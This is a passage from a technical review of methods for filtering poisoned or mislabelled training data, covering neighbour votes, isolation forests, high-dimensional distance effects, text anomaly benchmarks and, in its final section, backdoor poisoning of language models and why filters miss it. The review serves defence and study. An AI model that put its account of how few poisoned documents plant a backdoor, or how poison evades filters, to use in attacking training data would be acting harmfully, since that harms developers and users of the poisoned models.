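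The first test used 16 sets of 50 poisons, with k = 5,000. The second used 102 sets of 5 poisons, each in a training set of 500 images, with k = 50. In both tests, k equalled the number of images in a class.

| Filter | Sets of 50: poisons removed | Sets of 50: clean images removed | Sets of 5: poisons removed | Sets of 5: clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
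| Distance from class centre | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |
| One-class SVM | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% |
| Random removal | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 47 of 510 | 10.0% |

The class-centre filter removes the images farthest from the average embedding of their class. A one-class SVM draws a boundary around each class and removes the images outside it. None of the attacks succeeded after Deep k-NN filtering. After class-centre filtering, half of them succeeded in the first test and 1% in the second.

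The class-centre filter was at a disadvantage because it removes a fixed share of every class, while a vote can leave a class untouched if its members' neighbours agree with their labels. In the first test that share was 1%, or about 50 images from the poisoned class, and only about half of those were poisons. In the second test the share appears to have been 10%, or five images from each class of 50. Nearly all of the five images removed from the poisoned class were poisons, but the filter also had to remove five clean images from each of the other nine classes, or 45 of the 495 clean images (9.1%).

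Deep k-NN still removed more clean images than poisons. If the first test used all 50,000 training images, it removed about 300 clean images (0.6%) for every 50 poisons. Losing these clean images had little effect on accuracy, which was 74.6% with Deep k-NN and 74.5% after random removal.

The filter depends on the poison's embedding lying among examples with a different label. It would probably miss a photograph of a dog that is labelled "dog" and has a small patch in the corner, if the network still placed it among dogs. Researchers have since designed attacks with such filters in mind.

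### How many neighbours should vote

Poisons in a group all have the same label, so they can win the vote if k is too small. Peri and colleagues therefore recommend setting k to more than twice the number of poisons. With five poisons and k = 11, each poison has at most four poisoned neighbours, and the other seven are likely to come from the class that surrounds the group.

The vote needs a larger k than the k-th neighbour distance does, because the distance only has to reach one example outside the group. The vote also needs most of the outside neighbours to have the same label. If the seven outside neighbours in this example were split 3, 2 and 2 among three classes, the poisons' label would win with four votes. Peri and colleagues report that neighbourhoods usually contained only two classes, so this rarely mattered.

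A defender doesn't know the number of poisons, so their advice is to set k to between one and two times the number of examples in a class. k is then more than twice the number of poisons whenever poisons make up less than half of the class. In their tests with five poisons and 50 images per class, the filter started to work well at k = 10. Above k = 50, it stopped the attack on all eight network designs.

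The advice has an upper limit because each class has a limited number of images that can vote. Suppose every class has 50 images. A clean image then has 49 possible neighbours from its own class and 50 from a neighbouring class. If k = 99 and the neighbourhood contains all of these images, the clean image loses by one vote. In practice, images from several classes appear in the neighbourhood at much smaller values of k, so accuracy declines gradually. It fell slightly once k was more than twice the class size and sharply once k was more than four times the class size.

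Small classes cause a similar problem. Suppose the poisons are labelled "ship" and sit among pictures of frogs, but the dataset has only 20 frogs. With k = 100, at most 20 of a poison's neighbours can be labelled "frog", and the rest come from farther away and may include more than 20 ships. In the tests, the filter became less reliable when the surrounding class had less than 70% as many images as the others.

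Peri and colleagues fixed this by copying the images in small classes until all classes were the same size. With 20 frog images and 50 images in every other class, each frog image would count two and a half times on average. The filter then worked almost perfectly for every class size they tried, and accuracy improved by up to 8%. But the poisons in these tests had the label of a full-sized class. If they had the small class's label, this method would copy them too, giving them more votes.

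### When the network has learned the wrong labels

The networks that produced these embeddings were trained only on clean images. A defender may have only a network trained on the suspect data, and a network trained for long enough memorises wrong labels. It then tends to group examples by the labels it has learned, so the embedding of a bridge image labelled "pier" may move towards those of the piers.

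Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, measured this effect by training image classifiers on data with known label errors and flagging an example if most of its ten nearest neighbours had a different label. The table shows the share of examples flagged after 2 and 40 passes through the data. The human labels come from annotators of CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 classes.

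| Labels | Truly wrong | Flagged after 2 passes | Flagged after 40 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, human labels, milder set | 16.5% | 17.6% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-10, human labels, worst set | 39.4% | 45.0% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 58.4% | 84.9% | 25.0% |
| CIFAR-100, original labels | 0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |

With embeddings taken after two training passes, the vote's estimates were close to the truth for the milder human labels. After 40 passes, the networks had learned nearly all the wrong labels, and the vote missed most of them. On another set of human labels, with 5.2% errors, the same scoring rule had an AUC of 0.97 with embeddings taken after two passes and 0.56 with embeddings taken after 80.

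The 84.9% figure has a different cause, which is that the method flags an example when most of its neighbours have a different label. When 58.4% of labels are wrong at random, each neighbour of a correctly labelled example has only a 41.6% chance of sharing its label, so the chance that at least six of its ten neighbours disagree is about 59%. Adding these false alarms to the true errors gives about 83% flagged, close to the measured figure. The Deep k-NN rule should produce far fewer false alarms here because the wrong labels are spread over nine classes, so the correct label is still the most common.

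One solution is to train the network without labels. Sabolić, Grubišić and Šegvić did this in *Backdoor Defense through Self-Supervised and Generative Learning* (2024) to find backdoor poisons, using a method that learns to recognise altered versions of the same picture. A trigger usually changes a picture only slightly, so if an attacker adds one to a photograph of a dog and relabels it "aeroplane", the photograph's embedding still lies near those of other dogs. The embeddings of strongly altered clean-label poisons, however, moved away from those of the clean images in every class.

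Sabolić and colleagues therefore used two tests. They estimated how likely each embedding was under each class, then looked for examples that fitted another class better than their own and for examples that fitted no class. Training on the remaining data made the attacks much less successful.

This is the opposite of what worked for the poisoned image–caption pairs, where the detectors needed a network that had learned the backdoor. Scoring without labels can find poison only if it stands out from all other examples. When the score also uses the label, it can find poison even if the picture looks ordinary, and it works better if the network has not learned the false association.

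### Votes compared with confidence and loss

Most current detectors of wrong labels use a classifier's predictions instead of distances between embeddings. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025) describes several scores based on predictions. One is self-confidence, the probability that the classifier gives to an example's own label. The margin compares that probability with the one for the most likely class. Loss, the quantity that training is designed to reduce, is normally the negative logarithm of self-confidence, so the two give the same ranking.

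George and colleagues compared ten such detectors on 19 text and tabular datasets, training about three million models. Some detectors tracked an example's loss or margin during training, and others estimated how much the example influenced its own prediction. The benchmark included neither isolation forests nor neighbour votes. The paper's survey covers neighbour votes, but the team considered outlier detectors outside its scope.

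Automatic rules assigned the labels and were wrong for 3% to 50% of examples, depending on the dataset. Separate tests used random errors. No detector was clearly best. Correcting the 10% of labels that a detector ranked as least reliable usually improved the final model more than correcting a random 10%. However, a detector's performance on random errors did not predict its performance on errors made by the rules, so tests with randomly changed labels may be a poor guide to how well it finds real errors.

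A detector's AUC was also only weakly related to the quality of the model trained after filtering. George and colleagues suggest that the model's quality depends on which examples remain as well as how many errors the filter catches. For instance, removing the only examples of a rare kind can do more damage than removing the same number of near-duplicates.

Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, tested a similar family of detectors on images and tables. They assumed a reviewer who checks as many examples as there are errors, and measured the share of errors left afterwards. The most reliable method averaged each example's predicted probabilities over all of training, then computed the margin. This uses predictions from the early passes, before the network memorises the wrong labels. Pickler and colleagues also left out neighbour-voting methods,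 because these rely on additional pretrained networks.

Li and colleagues compared the two approaches using fully trained networks. The table gives the average AUC over 22 image settings and 9 text settings.

| Score | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of ten nearest neighbours | 0.733 | 0.534 |
| Loss | 0.838 | 0.564 |
| Distance to own class compared with nearest other class | 0.888 | 0.578 |
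| Label-swap | 0.949 | 0.723 |
| TracIn | 0.935 | 0.760 |

The third score compares an example's embedding with the average embedding of each class. Label-swap, the team's own method, computes how training on each example would change the network's parameters. It compares the pattern of these changes, ignoring their overall size, with the average pattern for each class. It then relabels the example as the closest other class and checks whether the pattern fits better. Memorising a label makes the changes smaller but largely preserves their pattern. TracIn adds up the size of such changes at several points during training, so it needs saved copies of the network.

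The neighbour vote did worst, but these networks had already memorised the wrong labels. Loss also works less well after memorisation. On the worst human labels for CIFAR-10, its AUC fell from 0.980 after two passes through the training data to 0.757 after 40.

A classifier can avoid memorising an example's label if it never trains on that example. Confident learning, the approach behind the earlier search for errors in ImageNet, trains several classifiers on different parts of the data and scores each example with one that has not seen it. In eleven of the image settings, it had an average AUC of 0.969, compared with 0.958 for label-swap. Training the extra classifiers took about 23 minutes on a GPU, while label-swap took 14 seconds to score 5,000 examples.

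A neighbour vote can also use embeddings from a network that has never seen the labels. Li and colleagues describe an existing method, SimiFeat, that does this with a separate pretrained network, but they did not test it because their own method uses only the network being examined. Their results are a good reason not to base the vote on embeddings from a network that has memorised its labels, but they do not show how a vote with independent embeddings compares with confident learning.

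Catching errors did improve the final models. In the same eleven settings, average accuracy was 77.3% with the errors left in, 85.8% after removing the examples with the highest loss, 90.2% after removing those flagged by label-swap, and 90.3% with confident learning.

### Errors that agree with one another

Random errors are easier to outvote than repeated ones. Suppose that 40% of the cat pictures in a dataset have the label "dog", and that each cat picture's neighbours are other cat pictures with the same error rate. With k = 10, the Deep k-NN rule would catch about 63% of the wrong labels and remove 17% of the right ones. With k = 100, it would catch about 97% and remove 2%.

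If the error rate rose to 60%, "dog" would be the majority label among the cats. With k = 100, the same rule would remove about 97% of the correctly labelled cats and keep nearly all the mislabelled ones. A larger k makes the vote more reliable only if most of the neighbours have the right label. This failure is a form of masking. It happens when the bad examples share a label and outnumber the correctly labelled examples around them, even if they are no closer together than the good ones.

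Confidence scores have the same weakness. Li and colleagues tested confident learning on CIFAR-100 and measured an AUC of 0.967 with about 60% of labels changed at random. When they instead moved 40% of each class's labels to one similar class, the AUC fell to 0.691, even though fewer labels were wrong. In that second test, loss had an AUC of 0.590 and label-swap 0.935. Correctly labelled examples were still in the majority, so the errors could still be detected, but confident learning and loss detected them poorly.

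*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) is an audit of a collection of 400,000 scanned documents whose labels contain frequent errors. The errors follow a pattern because nobody had specified the boundaries between categories, and the paper reports that a model trained on these labels learns the wrong convention and becomes confident in it. Human reviewers estimated the error rate because confident learning and two related methods all assume that most labels are right.

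The same gap between artificial and real errors appears in object detection, where labels include boxes drawn around objects. Earlier tests of error detectors mostly used artificial errors. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) tested them on real errors, such as missing or misplaced boxes, and every detector struggled.

An attacker who gave many similar pictures the same wrong label would create the same problem on purpose. How many poisoned examples the attacker needs depends on how many correctly labelled ones are nearby. It would take thousands to outvote thousands of pictures of ordinary dogs, but a few might be enough for a rare breed.

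### Rare but correct examples

The rule that removes small groups of poisons also removes small groups of unusual, correctly labelled examples. Suppose a dataset contains five photographs of hairless cats, and the network places them among dogs. With k = 11, each has at most four neighbours labelled "cat" and at least seven labelled "dog", so the vote removes all five. The five poisons above have the same neighbour counts, and nothing in the embeddings or labels distinguishes the two cases.

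George and colleagues explain that wrong labels are hardest to tell from useful exceptions where data are sparse. If hundreds of similar pictures are labelled "dog" and one is labelled "cat", the odd one is probably wrong. If there are only three similar pictures, two labelled "dog" and one "cat", the odd one could be an error or a useful exception. More data would help settle the question, but a different formula for the score may not.

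In their benchmark, filters tended to remove a larger share of the smaller classes than of the larger ones. Rare examples are hard for classifiers to learn, so they look like errors. The team also tried removing the same share of every class, which prevents a small class from disappearing. This made no consistent difference to the final model's performance, and it cannot protect a rare group inside a large class, such as the hairless cats.

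Disagreement among human labellers gives some idea of how many hard examples are correctly labelled. In one CIFAR-10 dataset used by Li and colleagues, about 50 people labelled each image, and the training label was one of theirs, chosen at random. Images where fewer than 90% of people chose the right class had 62% of the wrong labels and 10% of the right ones. But right labels were so much more common overall that about three quarters of these images were still labelled correctly. Flagging all of them would produce about three false alarms for every error found.

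Training for longer reduces false alarms but also hides errors. On CIFAR-100 with its original labels, the neighbour vote flagged 10% of the images after two passes and none after 40. Most of the early flags were probably on images the network had not yet learned to recognise. By the time it could recognise them, it would also have memorised any wrong labels, as the tests with known errors show. Confident learning avoids memorisation by scoring examples that its classifiers haven't seen, but it still flagged 4.6% of the images in this dataset.

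George and colleagues describe methods that keep a flagged input but ignore its label, so a rare picture can still help the model learn what pictures look like. This suits accidental errors, where only the label is suspect. Correcting the label can also work against some backdoors. Sabolić and colleagues replaced the wrong labels on poisoned examples with the class their embeddings resembled, then trained on them again, which taught the model that the trigger does not change the class. Relabelling does not help against clean-label poisons because their labels are already correct.

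## What high-dimensional embeddings do to both scores

Most of the worked examples so far put every point on a line, but an embedding usually has hundreds or thousands of features. With that many features, distances between points become more alike, which weakens the neighbour scores, and an isolation forest can test only a few of the features.

### Why distances bunch together

Suppose each feature is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared distance between two points is the sum of their squared differences over all d features. Each squared difference has a mean of 2 and a variance of 8, so the sum has a mean of 2d and a variance of 8d. The distance itself is about √(2d), with a standard deviation close to 1 however large d is.

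| Features | Mean distance | Standard deviation | As a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 52% |
| 20 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 16% |
| 1,024 | 45.2 | 1.0 | 2% |

This effect, known as distance concentration, also applies to nearest neighbours. *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes for Exact Similarity* (2008) gives the example of 10,000 random points in a 50-dimensional unit cube. The median distance to the nearest neighbour is 1.97 and the mean distance between two points is 2.87, so a point's nearest neighbour is about 69% as far away as a random point. For the same number of points in a square, the figure would be about 1%.

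Concentration of distances can hide an anomaly. Suppose a poisoned example is 9.5 standard deviations from the mean on one feature. It would be obvious if that were the only feature, but with 1,023 ordinary features as well, its distance to a typical clean point is 46.2, compared with 45.2 between two typical clean points. Distances between clean points vary by about 1 anyway.

*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) compares bell-curve, uniform, heavy-tailed and sparse data, and finds that distances bunch together at the same rate in all four once the features have the same scale. It concludes that concentration is a property of high-dimensional geometry. The shape of each feature's distribution may matter little, but correlation between features matters a lot. If 1,024 features are all mixtures of the same 20 independent numbers, distances can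 vary by 16%, as they do with 20 independent features.

### Fewer dimensions than features

Real data usually have this kind of correlation. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) notes that many high-dimensional datasets have a low intrinsic dimension, which greatly reduces concentration. The textbook *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) also describes high-dimensional data as lying on or near a surface of much lower dimension.

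Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, estimated the intrinsic dimensionality of embeddings of 10,000 Wikipedia texts. Their method uses the ratio of the distances from each text to its second and first nearest neighbours. In D dimensions, the median ratio is 2^(1/D), so the second neighbour is typically 3.5% farther away than the first if D is 20, but only 0.07% farther if D is 1,024. For five models that take a prompt along with the text, the estimates ranged from 11 to 81, although the embeddings had up to 4,096 features.

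One model's embeddings had an intrinsic dimension of 16 with a prompt for clustering and 81 with a prompt for search queries. A defender who screens text with such a model therefore partly sets the data's intrinsic dimension by choosing the prompt.

Neighbour distances respond less to density as the intrinsic dimension D increases, and DAO corrects for this. If the density around a poisoned example is a tenth of the usual value, its k-th neighbour is 10^(1/D) times as far away as usual. That is 12% farther for D = 20, which may be enough to affect the ranking, but only 0.2% farther for D = 1,024.

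The same formula helps explain why random batches worked so well on the poisoned image–caption pairs. Cutting the reference set from 2.3 million images to 2,048 makes it about 1,100 times sparser. In 20 dimensions, this increases a clean image's neighbour distance by only about 42%, whereas in two dimensions the distance would be 34 times as large. The distance can rise much more for a poisoned image from a tight group, because its neighbours in the smaller set lie outside that group.

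A larger dataset makes near neighbours easier to distinguish from the rest, but *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) finds that the improvement is very slow in high dimensions. In 20 dimensions, ten times as much data brings the neighbours only 11% closer.

### Hubs

If you list the ten nearest neighbours of every point in a dataset, a point appears in ten lists on average. In two dimensions, most points appear in roughly that many. In high dimensions, some points, called hubs, appear in a great many lists, while many others appear in none.

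When features are independent, how often a point appears in other points' nearest-neighbour lists depends on its distance from the centre of the data. With 1,024 normally distributed features, nearly all points are between 30 and 34 units from the centre. A point at 30.6 appears in about 90 lists, one at 32 in about one, and one at 33.4 in almost none. A point slightly closer to the centre is also slightly closer to the other points, and because all the distances are so similar, this small difference is enough to put it in many lists.

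A clean point far from the centre can therefore get a high anomaly score, while a poisoned example near the centre gets a low one. Hubs also distort neighbour votes, because a mislabelled hub appears in many examples' neighbour lists and so votes on all of their labels. A mislabelled point that appears in no lists has no effect on the votes.

Rescaling every embedding to length 1 puts all the points at the same distance from zero. This removes hubs that are due to length, as long as the average embedding is also close to zero. If it isn't, the points nearest the average direction can still be hubs, so it makes sense to subtract the average embedding before rescaling. Like cosine distance, rescaling makes it impossible to detect an example that is unusual only in its length.

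### Eight splits for a thousand features

An isolation forest with the default subsample size of 256 has a depth limit of 8, so each tree tests at most eight of an example's features along the example's path. If there are 1,024 features, the chance that a tree tests a particular one on that path is about 0.8%. In a forest of 100 trees, there is a 46% chance that no tree tests that feature for the example.

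Suppose a poisoned example is extreme on one feature and ordinary on the rest. Even if every split on that feature isolated it immediately, its expected depth would fall by only about 0.04. Chance alone typically shifts an average over 100 trees by about 0.2, so the example would not stand out. A more extreme value would not change this, because a split can do no more than isolate the example. The neighbour distance does grow with the value, and a shift of 30 standard deviations on one feature raises the typical distance from 45 to 54.

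An example that is extreme on half of its features is easy for the forest to find, since half of all splits can isolate it. But the forest can miss an example whose displacement is spread over too many features. A displacement of 10 units spread evenly over 1,024 features shifts each one by only 10/√1,024, or about 0.3 standard deviations.

Cutting at random angles, as the extended isolation forest does, doesn't remove this problem. In 1,024 dimensions, a displacement of 10 units measures only about 0.25 units on average along a random direction. If a point is unusual on only one feature, the extended forest tests that feature at every split instead of rarely, but each split captures only a tiny part of what would be a large signal on the feature itself.

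*Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2022) addresses a related weakness. If normal points form a ring and the anomalies are inside it, no single straight cut can separate the two. The method passes the data through several untrained neural networks with random weights. Each network combines many of the original features non-linearly into a new set, and the method builds ordinary isolation trees on these new features. A straight cut in the new features corresponds to a curved one in the original data.

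Xu and colleagues report that their method detects anomalies significantly better than the standard forest and its extensions on tables, graphs and time series. For embeddings, mixing the features ensures that every feature is tested, but it may still dilute a small anomaly in one feature too much to detect. Masking also remains possible.

Another option is to reduce the number of features first. Tsukagoshi and Sasano found that keeping only the first quarter of the features hardly affected performance on several language tasks. Two large models classified texts almost as well with 8 features as with all 3,584 or 4,096. Choosing the features at random, or using principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions with the most variation, gave similar overall trends.

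With 8 features instead of 4,096, an isolation forest could test most of them in each tree. But sorting texts into broad categories is easier than noticing a subtle change, and in the same experiments, search and sentence comparison got worse sooner as features were removed. PCA may also discard the one direction that would reveal rare poison because, as with spectral signatures, a small group adds little variation unless it is very far from the rest of the data.

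### Two benchmarks on text

Two benchmarks test these detectors on text embeddings. Both take datasets with known categories and treat one or more categories as anomalies, rather than using deliberately poisoned training data.

In *TAD-Bench*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on embeddings from eight models, using six datasets of spam, false news, hate speech and offensive language. They first removed most of the anomalies, so that the rest made up about 3% to 5% of each dataset. The detectors' training data included anomalies, as a scraped corpus would.

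In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2026) built twelve datasets from sources such as news, film reviews and email. They computed 33 embeddings of each text by varying the model and how its outputs for individual words were combined. Their detectors learned from one set of texts and scored another. The set sizes imply that the first set contained few or no anomalies. In the film-review dataset, for example, all 25,000 negative reviews, which count as anomalies, are in the second set.

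In Text-ADBench, the isolation forest had an average AUC of 0.68, while the k-th neighbour distance and LOF each had 0.78. The forest had a lower average than the neighbour distance on all twelve datasets. Xiao and Fan conclude that the neighbour distance is the best detector overall, but this is true only if each detector uses its best embedding for each dataset, which a user would need labels to choose. Averaged over all the embeddings, LOF was slightly ahead.

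Embeddings with the same number of features gave very different results. Two versions of the language model LLaMA-2 both produce embeddings with 4,096 features, but one was also trained on labelled examples of which texts belong together. On a dataset of text messages with spam as the anomalies, this extra training raised the AUC of the neighbour distance from 0.37 to 0.95 and that of the isolation forest from 0.72 to 0.93. So a forest that tests only a few features per tree can work well, presumably because the better embedding spreads the difference between spam and other messages over many features.

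The table shows AUCs from TAD-Bench for six of its embedding models, with the detectors at their default settings. It separates text-message spam from the other five datasets.

| Embedding model | Forest, text messages | Neighbour distance, text messages | LOF, text messages | Forest, other five | Neighbour distance, other five | LOF, other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ada-002 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
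| OpenAI 3-small | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| OpenAI 3-large | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| stella | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

On the other five datasets, the neighbour distance beat the isolation forest with every model. But it did so poorly on text messages that the two detectors had the same average AUC, 0.64, over all six datasets. Cao and colleagues still place the neighbour distance among the two most reliable detectors because they compare average ranks, which don't measure how badly a detector failed.

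None of the three detectors did well on hate speech or offensive tweets, where most AUCs were near or below 0.5. Such tweets often use the same words as ordinary ones but differ in intent, so their embeddings are scattered among the rest.

Film reviews are similar. Xiao and Fan gave Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023, some positive reviews and prompted it to score how unusual other reviews were. Its AUC was 0.73, compared with 0.55 for the neighbour distance on embeddings from a version of the same model. However, prompting did much worse than the neighbour distance on average over all twelve datasets, with an AUC of 0.56 against 0.79. A stronger current model would probably do better.

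### Spam that looks more normal than real messages

SMS-Spam, the text-message dataset in TAD-Bench, has 4,969 messages, of which 144 are spam. The neighbour distance had an AUC of 0.211 with the Qwen embeddings and 0.321 with stella, while the isolation forest had 0.620 and 0.738, respectively.

Results this far below 0.5 mean spam messages usually have closer neighbours than genuine messages. Cao and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of the embeddings and saw that spam formed compact clusters. They attribute this to repeated patterns such as web addresses, phone numbers and heavy punctuation. They did not measure how many messages were near-duplicates, so the clusters could consist of slightly altered copies or of different messages in the same style.

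Spam emails also formed clusters, but the neighbour distance detected them well, with AUCs from 0.83 to 0.89. On the same emails, LOF had AUCs below 0.41 with four of the six models. One would expect this from a loose cluster, where neighbour distances are high but similar from one spam email to the next. In a tight cluster, like that of the text messages, the neighbour distance also fails.

Text-ADBench is a useful check because it uses the same source of text messages and the same three OpenAI models. Its detectors searched for neighbours among 3,000 messages that, judging by the counts, were all or nearly all genuine, so a spam message could not pass as normal by being close to other spam.

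| Embedding model | Forest, spam in reference set | Forest, little or no spam | Neighbour distance, spam in reference set | Neighbour distance, little or no spam | LOF, spam in reference set | LOF, little or no spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ada-002 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI 3-small | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| OpenAI 3-large | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.86 |

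Both neighbour scores improved greatly, which is strong evidence that masking caused most of their failure in TAD-Bench. The benchmarks also differ in k and in which messages they include, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large change. The isolation forest did not improve consistently. Its main problem here was probably the number of features rather than masking.

With some older or less specialised embeddings, including those from BERT, GloVe and LLaMA-2 without extra training, the neighbour distance had AUCs of 0.24 to 0.37 even when the reference set held little or no spam. These embeddings put spam closer to genuine messages than genuine messages are to one another, so masking does not explain every bad result.

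Message length may be part of the reason. GloVe gives each word a fixed embedding, and the benchmark averages the embeddings in each message. The average of many words tends to lie near the centre of the data, while a message of one or two words can lie far out. If spam messages are longer, they will have nearer neighbours even without copying.

A larger k could reduce the masking in TAD-Bench, but it might need to be as high as 144 if all the spam is in one cluster. Cao and colleagues searched for better settings and list neighbourhood sizes of 5 to 40 for LOF. If they used the same range for the neighbour distance, they never tried a k above 40. With the best setting they found, the neighbour distance's AUC was still only 0.17 with OpenAI's largest model and 0.27 with Qwen.

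Smaller reference sets worked better. iNNE, which measures nearest-neighbour distances within small random subsamples, had AUCs of 0.59 to 0.80 on the text messages at its default settings, and 0.65 to 0.89 after the search. A subsample of 8 messages contains 0.2 spam messages on average, so it rarely contains two. Random batches, which helped the ordinary neighbour distance on the image–caption pairs, would probably help here too, since a batch of 50 messages contains one or two spam messages on average.

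## Poisoned text in language-model training data

The anomalies in the text benchmarks were existing categories such as spam, and they made up a few per cent of the data. Poison aimed at a language model can make up a far smaller share.

### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how much poisoned text it takes to create a backdoor. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The researchers normally used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and double the standard amount for their size. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, intended to make the model write gibberish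 whenever a trigger phrase appeared in its input.

The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but in none with 100. It was about as strong in the largest models as in the smallest, even though the largest had been trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

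The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a finished model on a smaller set of examples. This held even when the team increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The experiments covered only a few simple backdoors. In one test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The team did not check whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the safety training that commercial models usually receive.

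If clean documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest corpus has about 260 million documents, so 250 poisoned documents make up about one in a million. An isolation forest with the default settings builds its 100 trees from 25,600 documents, and there is a 97.5% chance that none of these is poisoned. A random batch of 2,048 documents contains 0.002 poisoned documents on average. Masking is therefore very unlikely with either detector, however similar the poisoned documents are.

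The rarity of poisoned documents causes other problems. An isolation forest built without any of them has trouble ranking them above the outermost clean documents. The neighbour distance doesn't have this problem, but even with an AUC of 0.999, it would rank an average of about 260,000 clean documents above each poisoned one.

The same 250 poisoned examples would make up 5% of a fine-tuning set of 5,000, which is enough for masking to return. Settings that work for pretraining text may therefore fail on fine-tuning data.

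A filter may not have to find every poisoned document. Removing 60% of 250 would leave 100, which was too few for the attack to work in these tests. But an attacker who expected filtering could insert 1,000, and the filter would then have to remove 90% to leave 100. Souly and colleagues list data filtering among the defences that need more research.

### Filtering crowdsourced examples

Companies sometimes fine-tune models on conversations contributed by users, some of whom may be malicious. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested whether filters could find 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 benign ones. The data were mathematics questions with answers, and the poisoned examples were meant to make the trained model reveal other people's contributions.

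Three of the filters were anomaly detectors made for text. CVDD learns a set of vectors that describe normal text, DATE trains a network on artificial tasks about words and whole passages, and SIK converts embeddings into sparse features. The fourth filter was a language model that judged each example on criteria such as relevance, safety and privacy. None of the four is an isolation forest or a plain nearest-neighbour distance, so the results don't directly show how well those two methods would have worked.

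After duplicates were removed, each detector scored the instructions alone, the responses alone, and the two together. The cut-off flagged 2% of the examples, about the true share of poisoned examples.

| Filter | Instructions: precision | Instructions: recall | Responses: precision | Responses: recall | Both: precision | Both: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0% | 0% | 36.9% | 38.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% |
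| DATE | 2.0% | 40.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SIK | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Language-model judge | – | – | – | – | 1.7% | 4.1% |

Five of the ten combinations found no poison. Flagging 2% of the examples at random would catch about 2% of the poison, so SIK did no better than chance even on the responses. The judge's precision and recall imply that it flagged around 235 examples, four of them poisoned, which is also about what chance would give.

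The best result came from applying CVDD to the responses, which gave an F1 score of 0.378, where F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). It still missed about three in five poisoned responses. Furukawa and Oprea say the filters failed because the poison resembled ordinary mathematics questions and answers and contained no harmful or garbled text.

DATE's 40% recall on the instructions is misleadingly high. The detector flagged about 100 instructions with 2% precision, so it found only two poisoned ones. If those two were 40% of the total, only five distinct poisoned instructions remained after deduplication, so the 100 poisoned examples must have shared about five instructions. The number flagged also implies that nearly all the benign instructions were distinct.

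Counting repeated instructions would therefore have exposed this poison, but removing duplicates hid the repetition from the detectors. Keeping the duplicates would not have helped a plain neighbour distance, because each poisoned instruction had about 20 copies, and most or all of them would have scored zero at k = 5. Counting repeats would miss poisoned instructions that were all worded differently.

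### A direct test of an isolation forest

It is hard to find published tests of isolation forests or neighbour distances on poisoned language-model data, particularly on pretraining text and on preference data, where people mark the better of two responses. The text-message benchmarks are closer to this problem than most of the literature, but their anomalies are ordinary spam.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested an isolation forest directly on poisoned training text. They worked with Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with responses. The poisoned responses made the trained model favour a subject, such as the United Kingdom, even though the responses didn't mention it. The researchers embedded each instruction together with its response, using a general-purpose sentence model, and ran the isolation forest on the embeddings. They also tried activation clustering,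 spectral signatures and SPECTRE, a later method that uses statistics less easily distorted by outliers.

None of the 11 data-level defences in the paper reliably stopped the attack, including one that had a language model rewrite every response and another that gave a language model a full description of the attack and asked it to find the poisoned text.

This is weaker evidence about the isolation forest than it sounds. Unless the paper states otherwise, every training example was poisoned. The forest then has no clean majority for the poison to stand out from, and deleting the top-ranked 10% leaves a set that is still entirely poisoned. A test with 250 poisoned examples among 50,000 clean ones would be more informative about ordinary screening.

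Other evidence in the paper suggests that the forest would have performed poorly there too. The team trained a classifier on labelled examples of clean responses and four kinds of poisoned ones, and it was right only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A forest that uses general-purpose embeddings and no labels is unlikely to do much better.

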